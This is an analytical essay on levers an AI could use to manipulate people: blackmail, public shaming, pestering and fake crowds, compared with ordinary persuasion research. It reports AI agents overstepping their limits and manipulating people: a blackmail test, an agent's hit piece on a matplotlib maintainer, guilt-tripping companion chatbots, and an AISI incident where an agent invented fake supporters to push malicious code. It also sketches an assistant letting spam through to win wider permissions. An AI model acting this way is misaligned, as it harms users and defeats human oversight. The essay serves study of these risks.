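The sociologist Stephen Whitehead argues in *AI does not need consciousness to manipulate us* that such systems have no malice and merely reproduce patterns that come from how people design, train and deploy them. He may be right about the malice, but the engineer's wife would still learn of the affair if the system carried out its threat.

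A more serious limitation is that the test measured whether a model would send a threat, but no real engineer had to decide whether to give in. A real engineer could switch the blackmailer off, which victims of human blackmail can't do. Suppose that doing so cut the chance of exposure after refusal from 0.6 to 0.1, while yielding would leave a chance of 0.05. With a harm of 100, yielding would then be worth only 5. To make yielding worth more, the model would have to arrange for the message to go out even if it was switched off, for example by scheduling an email, and convince the engineer that it had done so. Even then, he would have to weigh the risk of letting a system that had just threatened him keep access to his email.

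### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The best-known case outside a test dates from February 2026 and involved public shaming. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. An AI agent, a language model that can act on a computer by itself, had submitted a change meant to make matplotlib slightly faster. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, a framework for such agents. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. He had also set the task aside for beginners to practice on.

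The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping", told him to judge the code rather than the coder, and said his prejudice was hurting matplotlib (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Shambaugh writes in his series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code.

This differs from blackmail because the agent published first. Shambaugh could no longer prevent the exposure by giving in, though he could have hoped for a retraction. He did not accept the code, and the agent later posted an apology. The agent also had no real secret to reveal. It had researched him and written about 1,100 words, and Shambaugh says that its posts contained obvious factual errors.

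Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw still sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog and readers had not seen his account. This is the target's own impression rather than a survey, but it suggests that an inaccurate accusation can still do harm. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and had to retract the article.

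Shambaugh was also unusually hard to intimidate. He writes that he already knew the author was an AI agent, so he did not fear that an obsessive stranger might come after him. He had removed his personal information from data brokers, and he had hours to spend on a reply that day. A maintainer with something to hide and less time might have found it easier to accept a small change to the code.

It is uncertain how much a human had to do with the attack. The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the whole thing a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He had switched the agent between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. He said he gave it very little guidance, mostly in replies of five to ten words, and neither ordered the attack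 nor read the post before it appeared. One line of his statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests he left out a "not".

The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it not to let humans or AI bully it. It forbids leaking private information and being an asshole, and allows everything else. Shambaugh points out that the file contains none of the tricks people normally use to get around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator says he doesn't know when some of the more combative lines appeared, so the agent may have written part of its own instructions.

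Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept that up by hand, so software was almost certainly running the account. But the operator could have sent the agent a short message at any point, and the public record of its activity would not show it.

Li (2026) similarly used timing to study Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. OpenClaw agents wake up at set intervals, so evenly spaced posts suggest an agent is acting alone, and irregular ones suggest a human is stepping in. By this measure, 15.3% of active agents were autonomous and 54.8% were "human-influenced". Shambaugh cites the study as evidence that about 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans masquerading as bots. That overstates Li's finding, because Li counted agents rather than activity, and a person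 who occasionally steers an agent isn't pretending to be one.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but notes that someone could easily prompt one to do it. The operator's account deserves some suspicion because he stayed anonymous, had reason to play down his role, and left the agent running for six days after the attack.

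Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy changes little for the targets of such attacks, but it does matter for claim 4, which concerns a system's own reasons for using a lever. If the operator ordered the post, the case shows a person using a new tool for a familiar kind of harassment. If he didn't, an agent whose task was to fix bugs in scientific software attacked a man's reputation because he was in its way. The agent also did this ineffectively, because it published everything before trying to bargain.

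## Irritation: pestering, fatigue and anger

Someone who wants to annoy a person needs only a way to reach her, whereas a blackmailer has to find out something about her. The victim may give in to make the nuisance stop, or accept help from the person who secretly caused it. She may also get angry and stay to argue when she had meant to leave. The evidence about nuisances comes mostly from human fraudsters and ordinary software, while the evidence about anger comes from experiments with chatbots.

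### Giving in to make it stop

Many companies protect their accounts with a second check after the password. When someone enters the password, the account's owner gets a request on her phone to approve the login. An attacker who has the password but not the phone can keep trying to log in, and each attempt sends her another request.

Someone got into Uber's systems this way in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password from criminals. He tried repeatedly to log in, which sent the contractor a request for approval each time, and the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached other employees' accounts and several internal tools, and posted a message to the whole company.

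Uber's statement does not explain why the contractor approved the login. This is usually called a fatigue attack, which implies that the contractor got tired of the requests. But InfoQ (2022), a news site for software developers, reports that the attacker also posed as Uber's IT staff, so the contractor may have approved the login because it seemed legitimate.

Repetition can also succeed without tiring anyone. Suppose a person approves 2% of such requests by mistake, say by tapping the wrong button, and that this never changes however many she gets. The chance that she approves at least one of *n* requests is

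1 − 0.98ⁿ

which comes to about 18% after 10 requests, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. If the requests wear her down, the 2% rises as they continue and the attacker needs fewer of them. If they make her suspicious, it falls. A single approval after several refusals fits all of these possibilities, so the Uber case shows that pestering can work but not that weariness is the reason.

The same arithmetic shows why pestering suits software. A man who phones someone every evening has to spend his own evenings doing it, but a program can send the hundredth request as easily as the first. In *Keeping Consumers in the Dark*, a law-review note on nagging designs, Hung (2021) mentions that companies can use automated tools to spam consumers with marketing emails. An app can also nag by asking permission to send notifications, offering only "Yes" and "Not now" as answers, and asking again a few days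 later.

Lawyers and designers class nagging as a "dark pattern". Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them into doing something. They tested these designs by offering people a fake identity-theft protection service. People shown aggressive dark patterns were nearly four times as likely to subscribe as the control group, according to the University of Chicago Law School, and those shown mild ones were more than twice as likely.

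Irritation can't explain all of that increase. The conditions combined several tactics, and the law school's article *Dark Patterns* says that many respondents signed up inadvertently, which is different from giving in to pressure. The participants did at least believe that their own money was at stake, although the researchers never took any.

Aggressive tactics won more subscriptions than mild ones, but they were also more likely to provoke anger and backlash. That may not matter to a swindler who needs one payment, but it probably should matter to a system that needs the same person's cooperation for a year.

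Annoyance can also make people give up something they want. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025), a report on fraud, describes fake online shops that use AI chatbots for customer service. The chatbots stall customers who want refunds with scripted excuses, which delays them in asking their banks to reverse the payments. Microsoft gives no figure for how many customers give up. The method is plausible, since a chatbot can repeat excuses for hours and a customer may be tempted to abandon a small refund rather than keep arguing.

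### Causing a nuisance and offering to fix it

In 2024, a criminal group annoyed people without getting the blame. Microsoft (2024) describes how the group flooded employees' inboxes with unwanted email, then phoned them, posing as technical support and offering to fix the problem. Employees who accepted gave the caller remote access to their computers, and the attack could end with ransomware, software that locks a company's files until it pays.

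The employee is annoyed by the spam, and the caller appears to be on her side. She has a real problem, so accepting his help is reasonable if he is who he claims to be. Unlike someone who gives in to nagging, she may feel no pressure from him.

Humans carried out this fraud successfully through phone calls and impersonation, and Microsoft says it did not observe any use of AI in the group's attacks. The same report says AI tools can collect information about a company and build detailed profiles of its employees, which would help a caller sound as if he worked there.

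Psychologists have studied a similar sequence in which a threat appears and suddenly goes away. *"Fear-Then-Relief" Procedure for Producing Compliance* (Dolinski and Nawrat, 1998) reports four field experiments and one laboratory experiment. In one field experiment, people crossing a road illegally heard a police whistle, turned round and found no policeman. Someone then asked them to spend ten minutes filling in a questionnaire outdoors on a cold autumn day. They agreed more often than people who had crossed undisturbed. Drivers also became more helpful after what looked like a parking ticket under the wiper turned out to be a shampoo advertisement.

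The relief seems to matter more than the fear. *Two for the seesaw* (Dolinski, 2011) describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers told some students to expect mild electric shocks, then later told half of them that they would throw darts instead. While the students waited, a young woman asked each of them to help with a charity project for an orphanage. The students who no longer expected shocks agreed most often. Those who still expected them agreed less often than students who had never been frightened.

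Dolinski thinks that fear makes people drop what they are doing, and that sudden relief briefly leaves them without a plan, so they answer a request out of habit. In another of the street experiments, a collector gave people the useless reason that he had to collect as much money as possible. Undisturbed pedestrians hardly ever gave him anything, and they often asked who he was collecting for. People who had just heard the false whistle gave more readily with this reason than with none, and they rarely asked who the money was for.

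He and his colleagues tested the explanation in 2002. A man with dark glasses and a white stick suddenly grabbed shoppers by the shoulder as they left a mall. When the man only apologised, 53% of them agreed to fill in a questionnaire a moment later, compared with 30% of shoppers he hadn't grabbed. When he also asked how long it was until a certain hour, which made them look at their watches and do a sum, 30% agreed, the same as among shoppers he hadn't grabbed.

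Dolinski's experiments are only loosely parallel to the inbox fraud. A full inbox is more annoying than frightening, and it is still full when the false technician calls, whereas in the experiments the danger had passed before anyone made a request. Dolinski's results suggest that a person who is still under threat should be less compliant than usual, so the employee more likely agrees because she wants her email back. Relief might help the caller afterwards, if he stops the flood and then asks for one more small thing while she is still grateful.

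The watch result suggests that one defence is to make people stop and think before they agree. Microsoft has added a warning to its remote-help program, and users have to tick a box to acknowledge the risk before they let anyone in. The company says this should help people who are multitasking or preoccupied. Ticking a box is a weaker safeguard than doing a sum, because people can tick a box by habit. Microsoft also blocks an average of 4,415 suspicious connection attempts a day, which works whether or not the user is paying attention.

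### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

The best evidence about irritation caused by an AI concerns companion apps, which offer users a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six apps, and say goodbye after four exchanges.

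On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies.

Only the apps' side of these conversations was real, although the paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells". Real users often leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations that the researchers examined, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, though the rate exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. If those rates held on the five apps, about 4% to 9% of all conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye, and the users who talk most would get such replies more often.

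To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or with one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. The participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how much it would make them want to stop using the app.

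| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Wish to quit the app (midpoint 50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Chatbot has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Chatbot pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Chatbot complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Chatbot objects that the user is leaving early | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
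| Chatbot pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five messages increased engagement. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 14×", refers to the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. The figure is so large partly because people sent almost nothing after a neutral farewell. The most successful message extended conversations by a little over a minute.

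Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five replies, but not how long they stayed. Angry people seem to have sent a quick retort, such as "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Curiosity drove the response to "one more thing", the only reply that kept people for much longer than a minute. Enjoyment explained none of the increase, and neither did guilt, even when the chatbot pleaded.

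This analysis of the emotions is less certain than the finding that the messages had an effect. The researchers assigned the messages at random, but they could only ask people afterwards how angry or curious they had felt. Someone who had already typed several replies might decide that he must have been curious.

Some of the increase has a simpler explanation. People tend to answer questions, and "You're leaving already?" is a question, while "Goodbye and take care" ends the conversation. The participants were also saying goodbye because the researchers had told them to do so after 15 minutes, and some may have been happy to go on. They weren't staying for the small bonus for extra minutes, since nobody had told them about it in advance.

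De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative message. About three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. Even when the chatbot pretended to grab them by the arm, 43.5% were polite, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening. So some of the awkwardness people feel about refusing a person carries over to software. Here it only led them to type a few words, which is a much smaller concession than handing over a phone.

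The "one more thing" message worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, which suggests that these tactics may not need a long acquaintance. But both were short chats with a stranger, and they would not reveal an effect that grows over months, as guilt in particular might.

Some of these tactics also made people want to quit the app, as the last column of the table shows. The wish to quit rose sharply when the chatbot grabbed or pleaded, and less when it complained. It did not rise detectably after "one more thing" or after the objection to leaving early. But these people were only reading about a fictional app, and the phone-search experiment showed how badly people predict their own behaviour under social pressure, so some of those who said they would quit might well stay.

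De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the apps came to behave this way. Developers might have written instructions to discourage users from leaving, or the behaviour might have emerged from training. Most of the apps make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their owners benefit financially from longer conversations.

### Reactance and when pestering backfires

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that pressure often fails because of reactance, the urge to resist or do the opposite when one feels pushed. People who think someone is taking away a choice want that choice more and try to get it back. A user who was happy to chat for another minute may want to leave as soon as the chatbot says he can't.

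Reactance limits what a manipulator can achieve through irritation, but she can also exploit reactance. As Dolinski notes, salesmen tell a customer that an item is the last one because the threat of losing it makes it more desirable. A manipulator who knows that a man resents advice could recommend the opposite of what she wants. This is risky unless she can predict him well, because he may take the advice if he is in a good mood.

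Whether a pestered person gives in or resists depends partly on how much trouble the request seems to be. Dolinski describes a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and her colleagues, in which a man asked people at a copying machine to let him go ahead of them. When he had five copies to make, people accepted "because I have to make some copies" as readily as a real reason. When he had twenty, they agreed more often if he said he was in a rush. Langer thinks people start thinking about a request when agreeing without thought would greatly inconvenience them.

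Approving a login takes one tap, so it feels like a small request even when it opens a company's internal systems. Pestering should therefore work best when a request looks much smaller than it is. If a system asked an engineer fifty times to copy out a password, he would see the danger each time and would probably have told somebody by the fiftieth.

Pestering also fails if the target can easily get away. People can mute a phone or delete an app, and even Jessie's best message held them for less than two minutes on average. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone is in a much stronger position because they can't block him. A workplace assistant might have some of the same advantage. If an accounts clerk needs it to run the payroll, she can't ignore it on the last Friday of the month. But she can complain to her manager, and the company can replace the assistant.

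People's reactions also depend on whether they recognise that someone is manipulating them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a summary for a later talk, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity prompts less engagement when people perceive an intent to manipulate. In the experiment with the fictional app, readers rated all five messages as more manipulative than the neutral one. Yet the "one more thing" message did not make them want to quit, perhaps because it was polite. Similarly, the mild dark patterns provoked less anger than the aggressive ones.

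A system using irritation to manipulate people would therefore be more effective if it kept the irritation mild or made someone else appear responsible. An assistant that manages a person's email could let more junk through the filter for a week, then offer to fix the problem if she gave it wider permissions. She would be annoyed with the spammers and probably grateful to the assistant. This example is speculative, since people carried out the inbox frauds it resembles. But those people had to create the nuisance from outside and then persuade a stranger to let them in, whereas the assistant would already have access to the inbox and some of her trust.

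## Crowd pressure: false majorities and coordinated voices

A user can mute or complain about a single assistant that nags her, but a group is harder to ignore. If everybody else disagrees with her, she may wonder whether she has made a mistake and worry about what they will think of her.

Psychologists call these reactions informational and normative influence. Informational influence means taking other people's views as evidence about what is true, as when a tourist chooses the busier of two restaurants. Normative influence means going along with people to meet their expectations, as when she orders the fish because all her friends have ordered it and she doesn't want to be difficult. Unlike normative influence, informational influence doesn't require the target to care what people think of her. She only has to believe that the sources are competent and independent.

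Independence matters a great deal. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and each adviser picks the right one 70% of the time. If *n* advisers reach the same answer independently, the chance that they are right is

0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 0.3ⁿ)

which is 70% for one adviser, 93% for three and 99% for five. If the five are really one adviser using five names, the chance is still 70%. Someone who doesn't know this will be far too confident, even if she reasons perfectly well from what she can see.

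### Asch's line experiments

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people in a group to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious. Only one person in each group was a real participant, and the others worked for Asch. On certain trials, they all gave the same wrong answer aloud.

Even when the group was unanimous, the participants gave that wrong answer only about a third of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which runs a similar test on language models, gives the human figure as 32%, and *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) gives it as 37%.

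The effect was much weaker when one other person broke with the majority. A dissenter is evidence that the majority may be wrong, and the participant no longer has to disagree alone. A false crowd therefore works best if its target never hears from a real ally.

The correct answers in Asch's line test were easy to see, so many of the people who gave in were probably avoiding the discomfort of standing out. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that separates what people say in front of a group from what they think. Participants joined a video call with six people who were secretly following a script. Everyone answered moral dilemmas aloud, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and each participant then wrote an answer on an individual form. In this group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones.

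The experiment took place on a video call, so the crowd evidently doesn't have to be in the room. Software that generated six convincing faces and voices might produce the same pressure, though the experiment used real people and didn't test that. The pressure would get people to agree in public, for example in a meeting that approves a budget, but it would be of little use to a manipulator if they voted in private afterwards.

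### Crowds that people know are artificial

In 2018, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues tested whether a group of robots could make people conform as Asch's group had. Children went along with the robots' wrong answers, but adults did not. The adults may have trusted their own eyes and felt no need to fit in with robots.

Other robot studies are less reassuring. Venerina and colleagues mention one by Kramer, from the same year, in which people conformed to robots on visual tasks almost as often as they did to other people. According to Tsuchiya and Baba, people are generally less likely to follow robots than humans on simple visual tasks but rely on robots more when the answer is uncertain.

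Venerina and colleagues also tried a single machine voice on the moral dilemmas, telling some participants that an AI was taking the same test and playing them recorded answers in a robotic tone. People almost never pretended to agree with it. Only 0.8% of spoken answers differed from written ones, or 2.6% if the voice added a sentence or two of reasoning. One participant explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

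The comparison is between one machine and six people, so the number of voices may account for part of the gap. Venerina and colleagues also report that the voice that gave reasons moved opinions about as much as the human group did. That result is hard to trust because their measure of conformity seems backwards. They compared each person's answers with those of people who had faced no pressure and, as they describe it, counted a smaller difference as more conformity.

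Several AI agents may persuade people better than one. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Everyone knew the agents were AI and heard the same arguments, so only the number of agents changed. When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved about half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved slightly away from it.

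Five agents influenced people no more than three did, and not significantly more than one did, although people reported feeling more pressure from five than from one. Song and colleagues suspect reactance, in which people resist because they feel pressured. But they proposed this after seeing the results, and with about 30 people in each group, the difference between three agents and five could easily be chance.

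Some participants felt left out, and one compared the agents to "a high school clique". The software's host agent encouraged this by pointing out that the other agents all agreed. Even so, only 6 of the 30 people who faced five agents said they had felt pressure to agree.

People in this experiment did not seem to treat agreement among the agents as evidence. Song and colleagues suggest that people assume AI agents all draw on the same data, so agreement among five of them is just repetition. If so, people were correcting the arithmetic above in the right way.

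Tsuchiya and Baba found something different when the questions had correct answers. In their experiments, 348 people made predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. They then saw predictions from one or more AI advisers, each right 70% of the time, and could change their answers. The table gives the share of cases in which people with five advisers switched to the majority's answer.

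| Prediction | All five advisers agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Wanting a second date | 65% | 42% | 28% |

People were noticeably less willing to switch when one adviser dissented, as in Asch's experiments, although the drop was not statistically significant for income. The number of advisers made little difference by itself. Giving the advisers human faces, names and a chatty tone did not measurably change how often people followed them.

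The advisers' agreement arose naturally, so the cases on which all five agreed may also have been easier. Unanimous panels were usually right, so following them was usually sensible, but people also followed them when they were wrong. When three advisers all gave the wrong answer about someone's income, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when the advisers were split and the majority was wrong.

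These people reported little pressure, and no more from a panel than from a single adviser, so most of them were probably treating the panel as a source of information. The two results are compatible if people treat agreement among machines as evidence on questions of fact but feel it as mild social pressure on questions of opinion.

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) gives some support for this. In the study, 127 people discussed questions of fact and questions of value with three agents in a group chat. When all three agents opposed them, people changed their views fastest on questions of fact, while the changes on questions of value were smaller and less consistent. People changed their views least when two agents took their side and one opposed them.

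In a third version, one agent began as an opponent and the other two later joined it. People's confidence rose more slowly but kept rising, and ended higher than in the group with a single opponent. Lee and Lee think gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody has learned anything new. But some people became suspicious when agents switched sides without explanation. Others decided that repetitive or scripted voices were working together, and held to their own views more firmly.

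### What one system with many identities adds

The easiest way to avoid that suspicion is to hide that the voices are artificial. If Song and colleagues are right that people discount AI agents because they seem to share a source, then accounts that pass for unrelated humans should escape the discount and also exert the normative pressure that a known machine lacks. The experiments above didn't test this, but it follows fairly directly from the proposed explanations for why artificial crowds have weak influence.

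A human manipulator can also fake a crowd, but with more difficulty. Asch had to recruit and rehearse his helpers, and any of them could have given him away. A system that ran fifty accounts would have nobody to pay and no accomplice who might confess. It could keep the accounts active for a year, track what it had said through each one, and give them ordinary histories before using them to ask for anything.

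A superintelligence could also make its coordinated voices consistent, which seems to matter more than their number. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) examines mixed groups of humans and AI agents. A larger share of agents was not enough to steer the group; the agents also had to start out in agreement and keep expressing themselves in the same way. When agents made up a large share of the group, people were most willing to adopt the agents' wording and least satisfied with the outcome.

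If the target discovers that two accounts in such a crowd have the same owner, she will probably doubt all the others. She can also ask someone she has met in person, and a single honest friend may be enough to break the unanimity.

### Two attempts on open-source maintainers

Anyone can inspect and change open-source software, but a maintainer decides which changes to accept. Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers who know their contributors only online, which makes them good targets for a false crowd.

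XZ Utils is a small compression program that many Linux systems depend on, and for years one volunteer did most of the work on it. Accounts that appeared to belong to separate users complained that he was too slow and pressed him to hand over responsibility. He was tired, and he gradually gave a helpful contributor more control. That contributor later hid a back door in the program, which an engineer discovered in 2024.

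Nobody has publicly established who was behind the accounts, though many people suspect they were working with the contributor. It is also hard to know how much the complaints mattered, because the contributor had done useful work for a long time and an exhausted volunteer might have welcomed the help anyway. But the complaints gave the volunteer reason to think his users wanted a change, and made it more embarrassing for him to keep refusing.

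Two years later, an AI agent tried something similar by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the episode in its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

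In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

The refusal shows that a false crowd can fail against someone who examines what he is asked to approve. The volunteer at XZ Utils had a harder decision because he had to judge a colleague's intentions, which nobody can inspect the way a reviewer can check code for problems. The pressure in the AISI case also came within a few days, so the fake identities had little time to earn anybody's trust.

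One refusal is weak evidence of how often such pressure would work. If a false crowd persuaded one maintainer in three, roughly the rate at which Asch's participants gave in, a single attempt would usually fail, but an attacker who tried ten maintainers would probably succeed with at least one. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

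AISI had also made the behaviour more likely by allowing internet access and switching off filters that normally block misuse. A faulty prompt in some runs contributed too, by leading the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. Still, nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and it invented the false supporters on its own. Agents in later runs also found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so a fake identity can outlast the agent that created it. Scott Shambaugh, by contrast, faced one agent under one name.

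### AI swarms

Some researchers expect false crowds on a much larger scale. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues, including Nick Bostrom, warn that groups of AI agents could manipulate beliefs and behaviour across whole populations (2026). By their definition, which ScienceBlog quotes, the agents in a malicious swarm have persistent identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying their tone, and adapt to how people respond. They need little human oversight and can operate across several platforms.

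According to the Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy*, the main danger is that an illusion of widespread agreement can shift people's opinions and norms. The 2025 version of *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* adds that swarms could harass politicians, journalists or whistleblowers with personally tailored abuse. Thousands of artificial accounts could adapt their attacks to the target's responses and still look like a spontaneous public reaction. This would combine crowd pressure with public shaming, and the target would find it much harder to dismiss than a single hostile blog post.

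Large false crowds can form without AI. Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, recalls that a US regulator received 22 million public comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Perhaps half of them used stolen identities. The fake comments were crude, and anyone who read a batch of them could have become suspicious. AI accounts that varied their wording and answered questions would still seem real on a closer look, so AI mostly makes false crowds harder to detect.

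*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, is more cautious about the near future. It describes the full capabilities of swarms as emerging and not yet entrenched. For now, it considers a hybrid threat more likely, in which AI provides the scale and humans provide local knowledge, credibility and judgement. An outsider who gets a local joke or a family name wrong will not pass as a neighbour, however many accounts he runs. This objection applies less to a superintelligence, which would presumably have that knowledge itself.

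In the experiments on artificial crowds, five agents moved people no further than three, and voices that seemed coordinated provoked resistance. Those were short conversations with agents that people knew to be artificial, so they may understate what a disguised swarm could do over months. But they don't support the idea that influence grows in proportion to the number of voices. The 2025 version of the Science article also concedes that the effects may weaken where platforms do less to reward and amplify apparent popularity.

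A superintelligence might need only a few fake accounts to pressure one person. Changing the mood of a country could take thousands of convincing accounts, and platforms can look for statistically unlikely agreement among them. Three or four accounts would look ordinary in a discussion of a small software project, where their target might be the only other reader.

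## How these levers compare with ordinary persuasion

Pressure from a few fake accounts can make a maintainer give in without changing his mind. Most research on AI influence concerns more ordinary persuasion, in which a chatbot argues with people, usually about politics, and researchers measure how far their opinions move. These experiments are much larger than any study of embarrassment or pestering, so they provide the best evidence of how AI systems influence people. AI systems seem to change opinions mainly through information, but the evidence on how they change actions is thinner and less consistent.

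### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

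Larger models persuaded better, but with diminishing returns. The researchers measured size by how much computation went into training a model. Across all the models, ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points. If computation grows by a factor of *k*, the expected gain in points is

1.59 × log₁₀ *k*

so doubling it adds about half a point, and multiplying it by a hundred adds about three. To gain ten points this way, a developer would need roughly two million times as much computation, and nobody knows whether the trend would hold that far. Among the models that companies had finished training with their own methods, the researchers found no reliable gain from size at all.

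Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers also trained a second model to guess which of at least twelve draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent only that one. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. Tailoring the argument to each participant added less than one point.

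The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the largest effect of the eight. The instruction closest to social pressure was to show that other people agreed, especially similar or important ones, and it worked less well than facts. Appealing to the participant's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both worked less well than the plain instruction. No model was told to embarrass or pester anyone, so the experiment can't show how well those tactics would have worked.

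Each extra claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is only a correlation, because the researchers randomised the instructions and not the claims. An instruction that produces more facts may also change a reply's length or tone. But the same pattern appeared when they varied the model or its training.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Overall, about 81% of the claims were accurate. For the later version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate under the factual instruction and 78% under the others. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of saying more, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

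### Debaters and canvassers against AI

The 2025 experiments had no human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, added them in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three were about political opinions, and the fourth was about charity. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

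The humans had good reason to try hard, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best experts. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and spent about eight hours each on paid research. They still lost, as did every other group:

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
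| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement of about one point could easily be due to chance.

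Coaching could not enable the debaters to match the AI's length and speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37.

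This tie is probably the most useful result for comparing information with social weakness. If the AI were especially good at reading people and playing on their feelings, it should have kept part of its lead when its messages were short and slow, but it kept no detectable lead. In most of their conversations, the humans said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones.

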